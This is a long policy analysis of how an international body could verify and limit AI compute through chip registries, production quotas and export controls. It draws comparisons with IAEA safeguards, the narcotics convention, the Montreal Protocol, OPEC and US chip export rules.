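The IAEA has faced this problem with countries that joined the NPT late. South Africa signed its safeguards agreement in 1991, after years of making highly enriched uranium without full inspections. To check its opening declaration, the agency compared old operating records from the enrichment plants with the uranium that was left. This took about two years, with South Africa's cooperation. North Korea declared in 1992 that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion. Inspectors' samples indicated that it had done so several times, and the dispute led the IAEA to request a special inspection in 1993, which North Korea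 refused.

Used chips carry no physical evidence of where they have been, unlike plutonium, which a laboratory can test to estimate when it was separated. The best evidence is in the manufacturers' sales records, which cover nearly every advanced chip ever sold. If Nvidia and its competitors shared those records with the oversight body, it could subtract scrapped chips from total sales and compare the result with the sum of the opening declarations. The difference would set an upper bound on the number of hidden chips.

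Owners would need a reason to register their chips. The registry could offer an amnesty of perhaps six months, in which anyone could register a chip without explaining how they had obtained it. After that, customs officers and police could seize unregistered chips. Agreeing on an amnesty would be hardest with China, because an honest declaration would show how many chips had arrived there in breach of American law. The United States would have to give China a credible promise not to use the registry for prosecutions or new sanctions.

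Time would help somewhat, because if the stock kept doubling every seven months, chips sold before the registry began would make up only about 9% of the total after two years. But a compute limit depends on the absolute number of hidden chips, which would shrink only as they wore out. If governments also capped production, the stock would no longer double, and the old chips would remain a large share of the world's compute for much longer.

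## Could an international body set quotas for chip production?

A production quota would limit how many AI chips manufacturers may make each year, whereas a registry only records how many exist. The IAEA offers no model for a quota, because it doesn't cap how much uranium or plutonium a country may produce. Japan holds more than 40 tonnes of separated plutonium, or over 5,000 significant quantities, without breaking any safeguards rule. Under a clause in its Statute, the IAEA could require countries to deposit surplus plutonium, but it has never used that clause.

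The IAEA has verified a limit that others set. The 2015 nuclear deal limited Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium to 300 kilograms in the form of uranium hexafluoride. Iran and six major powers negotiated the limit, and IAEA inspectors measured the stock. In July 2019, a year after the United States left the deal, the inspectors reported that Iran had exceeded the limit. A compute body could divide the work in the same way, with governments setting the limit and inspectors counting chips. Agreeing on a limit for many countries at once would be harder, and the best precedents for that are the international agreements limiting morphine, refrigerants and oil.

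### Morphine and the system of estimates

The United Nations' 1961 *Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs* requires its parties to limit the manufacture, trade and use of narcotic drugs to medical and scientific purposes. Each government estimates every year how much of each drug its country will need. It sends these estimates to the International Narcotics Control Board (INCB), a panel of 13 independent experts in Vienna, which confirms them or asks for changes. If the government disagrees, the panel can publish its own estimate.

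The estimates then limit supply. Suppose that in one year a country's hospitals use 500 kilograms of morphine and its factories turn another 1,500 into codeine, both within the estimates. The country also exports 400 kilograms and adds 100 to its reserves to bring them up to the declared level. It may manufacture and import at most

500 + 1,500 + 400 + 100 = 2,500 kilograms.

If the country makes or imports 2,650 and still has the extra 150 at the end of the year, the INCB deducts that 150 from the next year's limit. The INCB can also tell other governments when a country has imported more than its estimates allow. Those governments must then stop exporting the drug to that country, with exceptions for urgent medical need.

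The convention leaves national governments to regulate companies by licensing factories and approving each shipment. The United Nations calls this "indirect control" in its history of the drug treaties. Countries outside the convention cannot easily escape it, because the INCB makes an estimate for any country that doesn't send one. This reach over non-members began with a 1931 treaty, according to UNODC's *The international system of narcotics control*. By August 2005, 184 of 210 countries and territories had joined the 1961 convention in its original or amended form, according to INCB (2005).

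States have followed the rules on legal drug manufacture fairly well. In the 1920s, licensed factories in Europe supplied much of the illegal market, whereas the INCB now finds few diversions from legal international trade. The rules have done much less to limit illegal production. Unlicensed Afghan farmers harvested an estimated 9,000 tonnes of opium in 2017. Unlicensed production is less worrying for chips than for drugs, because an advanced chip factory costs more than ten billion dollars, while anyone with a field can grow poppies.

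Chip quotas would probably share the convention's other weakness, which is that a ceiling based on need rises whenever officials accept a higher estimate of need. In the United States, the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) sets yearly production quotas for controlled drugs. According to the Justice Department's inspector general, the DEA raised the quota for the painkiller oxycodone by more than 400% between 2002 and 2013, while opioid deaths were rising. Manufacturers stayed within their quotas, which were far too high.

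### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, especially the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators and spray cans. It first required industrial countries to freeze production and consumption at 1986 levels and then to halve them by 1999. Later meetings agreed on a complete phase-out, which took effect in 1996. Developing countries had until 2010, and a fund financed by richer members paid for new equipment.

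Every member of the Montreal Protocol reports its production, imports and exports each year. The protocol defines a country's consumption as production plus imports minus exports, and weights each gas by how much it harms ozone. A manufacturer therefore gains nothing by switching to a smaller quantity of a more harmful gas.

From 1990, members also had to stop buying CFCs from countries outside the protocol, and from 1993 they had to stop selling to them. A government that stayed out would have lost its foreign customers and much of its supply. South Korea joined in 1992. Taiwan could not join because most governments do not recognise it as a state, but it followed the phase-out schedule to protect its exports.

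The protocol is the most successful of the three precedents. Its members have phased out about 99% of the substances it controls, though there were serious violations. In the mid-1990s smugglers were moving perhaps 20,000 tonnes of CFCs a year, and Russia missed the 1996 deadline and closed its last CFC plants only in 2000, with foreign money. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising since about 2012, although governments were declaring almost no production. A second team traced about half of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after other countries learned of the problem and Chinese authorities acted.

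The new CFC-11 emissions were missing from national reports, and researchers found them because the gas accumulates in the air, where any country can measure it. A hidden chip factory would leave no such trace. The CFC ban also opened a market for substitutes that the chemical companies could sell. AI chips have no comparable substitute, since any that trained models equally well would be just as dangerous and would need a quota too.

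### Oil

Five oil-exporting countries founded OPEC in 1960, and since 1982 its members have negotiated limits on their output to support the price of oil. Unlike the other two systems, OPEC has no treaty that bans excess production. It relies on outside analysts' estimates of output because members have reasons to understate what they pump.

The political scientist Jeff Colgan compared OPEC members' quotas with their output from 1982 to 2009 and found that they exceeded their quotas 96% of the time, by about 10% on average. Saudi Arabia at first compensated by cutting its own output from about ten million barrels a day in 1981 to less than three million in mid-1985. It then gave up and increased production, and the price collapsed in 1986. High prices had meanwhile paid for new fields in the North Sea and Alaska. OPEC's share of world output fell from about half in 1973 to less than a third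 in 1985.

OPEC's members want to sell oil at a high price, so each gains by producing a little more than it promised. A chipmaker under a quota would have the same motive. But governments that agreed to a compute limit because they feared AI would have a reason to enforce it that OPEC's members lack. Exceeding a chip quota by 10% would also do less harm than exceeding a limit on training runs by 10%, because a quota restricts only the total number of chips produced.

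### The quota in the Pause Button

Governments would first have to define which chips a quota covers. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest using computing density, memory bandwidth or benchmark results as criteria. In their proposal, countries or blocs would then set quotas for their own manufacturers under an international agreement, and could adjust them as risks, demand, political tensions or stockpiles changed. Their examples of these countries and blocs are the United States, the EU, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, but not China. A quota that excluded Chinese factories would do little except increase their market share.

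A manufacturer would need a licence to make covered chips above a set volume. If it exceeded its quota or falsified its figures, it could be fined, lose its licence, or lose access to public contracts and to essential inputs such as lithography machines and design software. The manufacturer would record each batch of wafers, with an identifier, in a digital ledger that nobody can alter. National regulators and international inspectors would compare the ledger with factory output and shipments. Al Ramiah and colleagues would model the audits on those of drug factories, where officials examine equipment and paperwork as well as the product.

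A ledger of this kind prevents later changes to entries but cannot show that they were true when made, so inspectors would still have to check how many chips on each wafer work.

Al Ramiah and colleagues cite the DEA's drug quotas as a model. The DEA, however, tries to let manufacturers make as much as patients legitimately need, whereas a compute quota would deliberately leave legitimate customers short. A compute quota would therefore meet more resistance, and the body would have to justify its ceiling by pointing to danger, which is much harder to estimate than the number of patients in pain.

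Under the American farm law of 1933, the government paid farmers to grow less. Farmers tended to take their poorest land out of use and put more fertiliser on the rest, so harvests fell by less than the planted area. Chipmakers would respond similarly to a quota on the number of chips, by making each one more powerful. Computing capacity can already grow faster than the number of chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, shipments of Google's chips rose by about 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026, to roughly 800,000, while their combined computing capacity doubled to two million H100-equivalents. A sensible quota would weight each chip by its performance, as the Montreal Protocol weights chemicals by how much they deplete the ozone layer.

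### Where the chips come from

AI chips come from only a few companies. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) estimates that the five largest designers had shipped about 20 million AI chips by late 2025. The computing capacity of new chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI.

| Stage | Main companies | How concentrated it is |
|---|---|---|
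| Design | Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD, Huawei | Nvidia had about half of the chips sold by late 2025 and over 66% of the computing capacity |
| Lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands) | The only maker of machines that use extreme ultraviolet light |
| Fabrication | TSMC (Taiwan) | About 90% of the world's advanced production |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) | Nearly the whole market |
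| Packaging | TSMC | The main supplier for leading AI chips |

A quota would probably work best at packaging, the step that joins the processor and its memory into a single unit. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest American chip designers used more than 90% of the world's supply of both high-bandwidth memory and TSMC's advanced packaging, but only about 12% of advanced processor production. The rest of the processors went into phones, laptops and other products. An inspector in a chip factory would have to pick out the one wafer in eight meant for AI chips, while almost everything on the packaging line would be an AI chip. Inspectors would also have fewer wafers to track, about 600,000 in packaging compared with more than three million in fabrication.

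A quota on packaging would take effect sooner than one on processor production, because packaging takes place about eight weeks before the finished chip ships, while the processor is made about 16 weeks before. But a chip designer could avoid a quota on packaging or memory by using slower memory. Huawei already does this for some chips because it cannot get enough fast memory.

China has a separate supply chain because American export rules have cut Huawei off from TSMC. China's main chip manufacturer is SMIC. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* projected that SMIC's advanced lines would grow from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. SMIC gets fewer working chips from each wafer than TSMC does. A Huawei processor also takes about eight months to make from the start of a wafer, compared with three months at TSMC, according to JP Morgan estimates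 in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*.

IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* cites a Bloomberg report that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026. Its smaller Chinese competitor Cambricon was aiming for 500,000, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*. These chips are weaker than Nvidia's, and the supply of memory limits how many of them Chinese companies can finish. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026. With only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay at about 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

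Huawei made some of its earlier chips from stockpiled processors. According to The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage of high-bandwidth memory*, SemiAnalysis estimated that the company had evaded export controls to accumulate more than 2.9 million processors made by TSMC. A quota would create the same incentive to hoard, so the body would need to count both unfinished processors and finished chips when the agreement begins.

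### Why a quota works slowly

Suppose the world has ten million AI chips in use, each as fast as an H100. A quota allows two million new ones a year, and owners retire 25% of the old stock annually. If S is the number of chips at the start of a year, the number at the end is

0.75 × S + 2 million.

The stock falls to 9.5 million chips after one year and 9.1 million after two. The decline slows because annual retirements fall as the stock shrinks. The stock approaches eight million but never falls below it, because at that level the 25% of chips retired each year would equal the two million produced.

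A developer with a tenth of that stock would have 800,000 chips. At 40% utilization, each performs about 3.1 × 10²¹ FLOP in 90 days, so together they could perform

800,000 × 3.1 × 10²¹ ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

That is five times the largest training run publicly known in mid-2026, which Epoch AI put at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and 2,500 times the ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP in the MIRI drafts. The same chips would reach that ceiling in less than an hour. A quota therefore limits the world's total capacity over years, but it cannot cap a single run. Capping individual runs would need its own rule and inspections.

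The example assumes that new chips never get faster, but Epoch AI finds that performance per chip has grown by a factor of about 1.6 a year since 2015. If the two million chips allowed each year improved at that rate, the number of chips would fall while their total capacity rose.

| Years after the quota starts | Chips in use (millions) | Capacity if new chips improve 1.6 times a year (millions of H100-equivalents) | Capacity if all production stops (millions of H100-equivalents) |
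|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 7.5 |
| 2 | 9.1 | 10.3 | 5.6 |
| 3 | 8.8 | 12.9 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 8.5 | 26.5 | 2.4 |

After five years the world would have 15% fewer chips but more than two and a half times the computing capacity. A quota in H100-equivalents would avoid this, but it would force manufacturers to make fewer chips each year as chips improved.

Even if chip production stopped completely, large training runs would remain possible for years. If 25% of chips were retired each year, a stock of ten million would take about 20 years to fall to the 32,000 needed for a 90-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP.

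The result also depends heavily on the retirement rate. Epoch AI puts the typical lifespan of an Nvidia chip at three to six years, so very roughly between a third and a sixth of the stock is retired each year. With two million new chips a year, the stock would settle at six million if a third were retired annually and 12 million if a sixth were, so at the lower rate a quota would let the stock grow. A quota would probably push owners towards the longer lifespan. Companies discard working chips today mainly because better ones are available, and they would repair and keep old chips if replacements were scarce.

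A quota of two million H100-equivalents a year would cut production by almost 90%. The five largest chip designers shipped about 4.5 million in the last quarter of 2025, according to Voronoi's *Ranked*, which is a rate of about 18 million a year. If governments only froze production at that rate, and owners retired a quarter of the stock each year, the stock would grow until it reached about 72 million. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that about 20 million had been sold by the end of 2025.

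A freeze would still leave inspectors with far fewer new data centres to deal with. Output has been growing 2.5 times a year, and after two more years at that pace manufacturers would be adding about six times as much capacity annually as they did at the start. Reducing the inspectors' workload is a better argument for a quota than the hope that it would make large runs impossible.

### Who would get the quota?

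The easiest rule to calculate is a share based on past output, as in the Montreal Protocol. Based on shipments in late 2025, a total quota of two million H100-equivalents would give Nvidia about 1.3 million, Google 430,000 and Huawei 58,000. Established companies would like this rule because it would protect them from new competitors. China would reject it because it would make the effect of American export controls permanent.

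Quotas based on past output also need a base year. The Montreal Protocol's negotiators chose 1986, which had already ended when they signed, so nobody could raise production to earn a larger share. Negotiators on AI chips would also have to choose a past year, but because the industry's output grows 2.5-fold each year, limiting production to the level of just one year earlier would immediately cut it by 60%.

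A rule based on need would follow the narcotics convention. Doctors can estimate how many patients will need morphine, but a country's use of computing has no natural limit, and every government would have a reason to submit a high figure. OPEC had this problem in the 1980s, when members expected their oil reserves to count in negotiations over quotas. Several suddenly declared much larger reserves, and Kuwait raised its figure by about 40% in a year without a matching discovery. A compute body could at least ask for evidence, such as contracts, power connections and existing use, but that would again favour countries that already have data centres.

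No American government would sign an agreement that allocated chips by population, even though equal shares per person look fair. The United States has about 4% of the world's population, so it would get about 80,000 of the two million, while China would get about 340,000 and India slightly more. By contrast, 72% of the AI computing capacity sold since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Epoch AI.

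Most countries have no factory that could make AI chips, so they would need to be able to sell their share of the quota. Ghana, for example, could sell its production rights to TSMC or exchange them for time in a data centre. The Montreal Protocol lets members transfer production to one another within the overall limit. Tradable shares would give poorer countries a reason to support the quota, though the richest buyers would still end up with most of the chips.

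It is also unclear which country's quota a chip should count against. Nvidia designs its chips in California, a Taiwanese factory makes them with Dutch machines, and the memory usually comes from South Korea. If chips count against the quota of the country that manufactures them, as Al Ramiah and colleagues propose, Taiwan would receive most of the world's allowance. But Taiwan cannot join UN treaties, and China would object to any agreement that treated it as a state. The IAEA works around this by inspecting Taiwan's nuclear plants under old agreements that also involve the United States, although Taiwan has not been a member since the early 1970s. A compute treaty could similarly put TSMC's output under a separate arrangement.

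A mixed rule would probably have the best chance of being accepted. The body could allocate most of the quota by recent output, so that the leading producers would agree to it, and auction a growing share each year. Newcomers could then buy quota, and the revenue could compensate countries without factories.

### Higher prices

A quota low enough to reduce chip production would raise chip prices. Manufacturers already earn a great deal from scarcity. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's B200, a successor to the H100, costs about $6,400 to produce, and Nvidia's chief executive said in 2024 that it would sell for $30,000 to $40,000. If governments gave quotas away, the higher prices would mostly increase the profits of Nvidia, TSMC and the memory companies, which could make the industry more willing to accept a limit. If governments auctioned the quotas, they would collect much of that money themselves.

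A group of manufacturers that agreed to restrict supply would normally be an illegal cartel. In 2005, Samsung and Hynix (now SK Hynix) pleaded guilty in the United States to fixing the price of computer memory, and Micron avoided a fine by cooperating. Al Ramiah and colleagues' "Chip Producers Alliance" would therefore need an exemption from competition law, and governments rather than companies should decide its quotas.

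The higher price would also affect many users who never train a large model. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than four million of the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents operating at the end of 2025. Google and Meta also train frontier models, but much of the rest of the world's capacity runs existing models or serves other businesses and researchers. Hospitals analysing scans and universities studying proteins would have to compete for chips with companies that can raise tens of billions of dollars. Those companies would probably win, so a simple quota could concentrate computing in the firms whose training runs it was meant to restrain. The body could reserve part of the quota for hospitals and universities, but would then need to check that they did not rent out their chips.

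Phone and car makers might benefit from a quota that covered only AI chips. In 2025, demand for AI chips raised memory prices for phones, cars and game consoles, because the same companies make memory for all of them. Under such a quota, some of the memory production that went to AI chips could return to ordinary products.

### Factories outside the agreement

Higher prices would also reward anyone who made chips outside the quota, just as high oil prices funded new fields outside OPEC. But a country would need years and foreign machines to build an advanced factory, so the agreement would have more time to respond than OPEC had. Its members could follow the Montreal Protocol and refuse to trade with non-members. A membership that included the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the United States could withhold almost everything a new factory needs.

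That threat works best against countries that still have access to the machines. It would persuade India or the Gulf states more easily than China, which has already lost much of its access and has spent years building its own industry in response. If China stayed outside while the others held their production constant, Huawei would need almost five years to match Nvidia's output, even if it started at 4% of that output and doubled its own every year. Epoch AI's estimate of Chinese memory supply suggests it would take longer.

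But China could break a limit on training runs without catching up in chip production. If it produced just 1% as much computing power as Nvidia was shipping in late 2025, it would add nearly 120,000 H100-equivalents a year, almost four times what a 90-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP requires. A quota without China could still cover most of the world's computing capacity, but it could not prevent China from exceeding the limit.

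A country could also join, buy machines, build factories and then leave. Chips sold to such a member would lose most of their value within a few years, but a factory could keep making new ones for much longer, so the agreement should restrict machines more tightly than chips. Members might lease lithography machines instead of selling them, with the supplier's engineers on site. These machines need regular parts and maintenance, and a country that lost both would struggle to keep production going.

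## Who would control exports of AI chips?

Most countries have to buy their advanced chips abroad, so whoever licenses those sales has power over their AI industries. National governments license nuclear exports, and the IAEA only checks what happens to the material afterwards. AI chips also need export licences, mostly American ones, but these are mainly meant to keep the United States ahead of China. A compute limit would need licences that depend on whether the buyer respects the limit.

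### From one sentence in the NPT to an export licence

Article III.2 of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by the UN disarmament office (UNODA), bars members from providing nuclear material to a state without nuclear weapons unless the material is under IAEA safeguards. The same condition applies to equipment "especially designed or prepared" for processing, using or producing material such as plutonium and enriched uranium, but the treaty doesn't define which equipment counts. The rule binds the seller even if the buyer has never joined the treaty.

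Fifteen supplier states met in Vienna between 1971 and 1974, under the Swiss professor Claude Zangger, to agree on which nuclear exports should require safeguards. They drew up a "trigger list" of items whose export triggers safeguards. The Zangger Committee (2026) describes its decisions as informal and not legally binding. Each member promised to apply the list through its own export law, and most wrote to the IAEA to say so. The committee now has 39 members, including the United States, China and Russia.

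It keeps revising the list. In 1984 it added detail on gas centrifuges, and in November 2025 it made clear that heavy water is controlled only if it is meant for a reactor.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group has 48 member governments and stricter conditions. One part of its guidelines covers nuclear material and specialised equipment, and the other covers goods with other industrial uses, such as certain valves, pumps and lasers (Reitmann, 2025, *The Nuclear Suppliers Group*). Members can also refuse to export an unlisted item if they suspect it will end up in a weapons programme.

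Suppose a Japanese company wants to sell coolant pumps for a reactor in Vietnam. It applies to the Japanese government for a licence. The pumps are on the list, so officials check that Vietnam has a comprehensive safeguards agreement, protects its nuclear material to IAEA standards and promises not to use the pumps for nuclear explosives or resell them without the same conditions. If another member has already refused to sell Vietnam the same item, the Japanese officials consult that government first, so that a buyer can't try one supplier after another. Japan then issues the licence and, under its Additional Protocol, reports the export to the IAEA. The agency's inspectors check the reactor's fuel but play no part in the licensing decision.

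| Task | Nuclear exports | AI chips in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Set the basic condition of sale | NPT Article III.2 | No treaty does this |
| Agree on the list of goods | Zangger Committee and Nuclear Suppliers Group | The US Commerce Department, with separate lists in allied countries |
| Issue licences | Each exporting government | Each exporting government, though American rules also cover many foreign-made chips |
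| Check the buyer | IAEA inspectors | Exporters and a small number of American officials |

The biggest gap in the right-hand column is in the last row. American officials can visit a foreign buyer only if the buyer's government lets them in, and they work for the exporting country. An oversight body could take over these visits without issuing export licences.

### India in 1974 and 2008

In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device. The plutonium came from a Canadian-supplied research reactor that used American heavy water. India had promised Canada that it would use the reactor only for peaceful purposes, and it called the explosion peaceful. India had not joined the NPT, and IAEA inspectors had no access to the reactor.

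The American secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, then asked the main suppliers to agree on common rules. French diplomats replied that restricting sales to unstable countries was "dangerous ground", according to the National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative*. France was a large exporter and had not joined the NPT, so it was outside the Zangger Committee. It took part after Kissinger gave assurances, and seven suppliers began meeting in London in 1975. Their 1978 guidelines required safeguards on what they sold. The group did not require buyers without nuclear weapons to have safeguards on all their nuclear activities until 1992, after the discovery of Iraq's secret programme.

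The group could include France because it was informal. A similar group for chips could include Taiwan, which cannot join a UN treaty. Reitmann notes that many governments apply the nuclear guidelines without being members, and that some of the world's largest shipping hubs do so very well. Taiwan could likewise apply an agreed chip list without being a member if China objected to its joining.

In 2008 the United States persuaded the Nuclear Suppliers Group to exempt India from the 1992 rule. President George W. Bush wanted India as a strategic partner, and American, French and Russian companies hoped to sell it reactors. India promised to separate its civilian plants from its military ones, accept IAEA safeguards on the civilian plants, conclude an Additional Protocol and continue its moratorium on nuclear tests. In return, the *India NSG Exemption* (2008) allowed suppliers to sell it listed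 goods "for peaceful purposes and use in IAEA safeguarded civil nuclear facilities". India kept its weapons and did not join the NPT. In 2015 a Canadian company agreed to sell it uranium.

Any member could have blocked the exemption, and Austria, Ireland and New Zealand resisted it before giving way. The strength of a rule that depends on consensus therefore depends on whether members will refuse a powerful partner. Russia and China had already stretched the rules on their own. Russia supplied India with fuel and equipment, claiming that reactor safety was at stake and that an older agreement required the sales. In 2004, China also cited an older agreement to justify supplying reactors to Pakistan. Other members disputed these claims but could not stop the shipments.

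The exemption put more Indian plants under inspection, but it also showed states that had given up nuclear weapons that a large enough country could keep them and still get much of the same trade. Members of a compute agreement would be tempted to grant similar exemptions whenever a valuable customer refused to join, and every exemption would weaken other states' reasons for accepting the limit.

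### Export controls without an inspectorate

Al Ramiah and colleagues base their export rules on the Wassenaar Arrangement, which began in 1996. Its members agree by consensus on lists of arms and sensitive goods, put the lists into national law, and notify each other of sensitive sales and refused licences. One member's refusal does not oblige the others to refuse. The arrangement has no inspectors and, unlike the Nuclear Suppliers Group, no separate agency to check what buyers do.

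*International law and advanced AI* (Baker, 2024) calls the Wassenaar Arrangement a way for Western states to harmonize their controls. But Russia has been a member from the start, and since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 it has blocked many changes to the control lists. Other members have responded by adding controls without Wassenaar's agreement. In September 2024 the United States added quantum computers and some advanced chipmaking equipment to its own list, and waived the licence requirement for exports to countries with equivalent controls. In 2025 the European Commission added similar items to the EU list.

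Russia could veto a chip limit proposed under the Wassenaar Arrangement, and China, which is not a member, could ignore one that was adopted. Al Ramiah and colleagues concede that the arrangement would have to become much stronger, and they cite research that found it had no noticeable effect on arms sales.

Wassenaar replaced the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM), through which the United States and its allies restricted trade with the Soviet bloc until 1994. COCOM was stricter, since any member could block another's request for an exception to sell embargoed goods. This worked because the members had a common adversary. If a committee that included the United States and China had to approve every large chip sale unanimously, either country could use its veto to hold back the other's companies.

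### The chip rules of 2025 and 2026

The United States began restricting sales of AI chips to China in October 2022. Its rules measure a chip's "total processing performance", which is its speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 does about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its score is

990 × 16 ≈ 15,800.

Since October 2023, data-centre chips with a score of 4,800 or more have needed a licence for export to China and several dozen other countries, including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

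For three years the United States refused to license Nvidia's best chips for export to China. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, which is as fast as the H100 but has more memory, to approved Chinese customers if the American government received 25% of the proceeds. Under a Commerce Department rule issued in January 2026, officials consider licences case by case for chips that score below 21,000. The H200 qualifies, but the newer B200, at about 36,000, does not. The seller must have the chips tested in the United States and show that American customers are not facing shortages. For each model, it may ship to China at most half as many chips as it has shipped to customers in the United States.

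The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the government collects its 25% charge as an import tariff when the chips arrive from Taiwan for testing.

Other buyers have negotiated separately. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved sales of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each to G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia, on condition that both companies met security and reporting requirements. The export rules mostly cover shipments, so a Chinese company could still rent American chips in a third country and use them remotely. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would let the Commerce Department control this remote access.

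Allied governments restrict the machines that make chips. The Netherlands has never let ASML sell its extreme ultraviolet machines to China, and in 2023 and 2024 it began requiring export licences for many of the older machines that China was still buying. Japan imposed export controls on 23 types of chipmaking equipment in July 2023. Taiwan added Huawei and SMIC to its list of restricted customers in June 2025. Each government made these decisions separately, often under American pressure.

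China has responded by restricting materials that other countries need. Exporters of gallium and germanium, two metals used in some kinds of chip, have needed Chinese licences since August 2023. China added several rare earths in April 2025. In October 2025 it announced that foreign manufacturers would need its permission to export some goods if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of their value. Goods for advanced chips would get special scrutiny. After Trump and Xi Jinping met later that month, China suspended the October rules, and the United States in turn suspended a new rule that extended its controls to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. Both suspensions were originally due to end in November 2026.

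The Chinese government has also discouraged its companies from buying American chips, which reduces the leverage a supplier gets from controlling them. In 2025 it told large technology firms to stop ordering some Nvidia models. In January 2026 Reuters reported that Chinese customs officials were turning away Nvidia's H200 chips just after the United States had cleared them for sale. Reuters later reported that the Chinese government had approved a first batch.

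### A national lead and a common ceiling

The January 2026 rule contains a ceiling on purchases, but it has little to do with safety. Suppose American customers have received 400,000 H200s. Nvidia may then ship up to 200,000 to China, which at 40% utilization could perform

200,000 × 3.1 × 10²¹ ≈ 6.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP

in 90 days. If American customers buy twice as many, China's allowance also doubles. The rule preserves a ratio between the two countries, while a compute limit would have to restrict the size of training runs in both.

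American export controls do not restrict what an American company trains at home. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, *Winning the Race*, aims to spread American AI technology among allies and deny it to rivals. Officials applying the current controls consider whether a sale would help an adversary's military or industry. Enforcing a compute limit would instead require officials to check whether the buyer has declared its clusters and admitted inspectors, even if the buyer is an American company.

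A safety agreement would need some of the same tools as current American export controls, including technical definitions of chips, licensing offices, customs checks and a list of suspicious buyers. Baker suggests that American rules could become the basis for an allied export regime. But those rules are directed against China, one of the two countries whose participation a compute limit most needs. China would have good reason to suspect that a refusal on "safety" grounds was a continuation of the old policy. An oversight body could address that suspicion only by publishing its criteria and applying them equally to American and Chinese buyers.

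The 25% payment makes such an offer harder, because the United States can't easily use a chip as a reward for accepting inspections if China can already buy that chip.

### Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement

Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement to accompany his international AI agency, as the NPT accompanies the IAEA. Members would export large quantities of the most advanced chips only to countries that the agency had found to be following its safeguards. A country that failed could fix its safety rules and apply again.

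Belfield would start with the registry, the chain of custody and the location checks. Exporting countries would withhold chips only in the last stage. The earlier stages would also help the United States enforce its existing controls, so governments could begin them before deciding whether to withhold chips. The scope would be narrow, because the most advanced AI chips make up fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips, according to an estimate Belfield cites.

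Belfield takes Article III of the NPT as his model, but describes it as a ban on exports to states that have not been found compliant with safeguards. The article requires only that safeguards apply to the nuclear material. Belfield's test is more demanding, because someone must judge a country's whole regulatory system before each approval. The IAEA's Board makes comparable judgements only in rare disputes, and its members often disagree.

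Belfield gives three reasons why producers such as the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea might join. They would want to prevent dangerous models from being trained abroad without oversight, stop a "compute haven" with weak rules from undercutting their own companies, and keep their own access to chips. Few countries would have to agree at first, since the main suppliers are all American allies or partners. Baker points out that a small group reaches agreement faster but lacks legitimacy, and suggests that it commit to admitting any state that accepts the rules. The 1990 chemical weapons agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union similarly included a pledge to work towards a worldwide ban.

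Belfield acknowledges three objections to his plan: it would encourage smuggling and homegrown chip industries, it would divide the world into countries that are allowed a dangerous capability and countries that are not, and it could antagonise China. On China, he replied in 2024 that American controls already cut off all access to advanced chips, so his agreement would at least offer China a way to regain it. That reply is weaker now that the United States sells China the H200 without asking it to regulate AI in return. Events have also cast doubt on his expectation that bipartisan support would keep the controls in place.

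A larger difficulty is that the threat of cutting off chips works only against countries whose suppliers would carry it out. The United States imports most of its AI chips from Taiwan, but Taiwan relies on American military support and would be very unlikely to refuse to ship them. The agreement could constrain the United Arab Emirates or Malaysia, but it could not make the United States limit its own training runs.

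Belfield also argues that countries can't escape export controls by stockpiling chips, because chips go out of date within a few years. That is true for a company competing to build the best model, but a developer could break a fixed limit with old chips. A few hundred H100s would be enough to reach the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in the MIRI drafts. Withholding new chips would therefore punish a country for breaking the limit but wouldn't prevent it from doing so.

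### Buyer classes and purchase ceilings

Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a Global AI Oversight Council that would sort buyers into classes and decide how many chips each class may receive. National officials would judge every application by the type of chip, the buyer, the intended use and the quantity. Large buyers would have to accept visits, and excessive stockpiling would bring penalties. The plan doesn't name the classes or give any figures.

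In January 2025, during its last week in office, the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, a short-lived rule that sorted countries into three groups.

| Group | Examples | Limit on advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| The United States and 18 close partners | Japan, Germany, Taiwan | Almost none for use within the group |
| Most other countries | India, Poland, Switzerland | About 50,000 H100s per country for 2025 to 2027, with larger amounts for approved companies |
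| Countries under American arms embargoes, and Macau | China, Russia, Iran | In effect, a ban |

Each country's ceiling was 790 million points of total processing performance, or 50,000 H100s at 15,800 points per chip. A country could double the ceiling by signing an agreement with the United States. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s needed no licence and did not count towards it.

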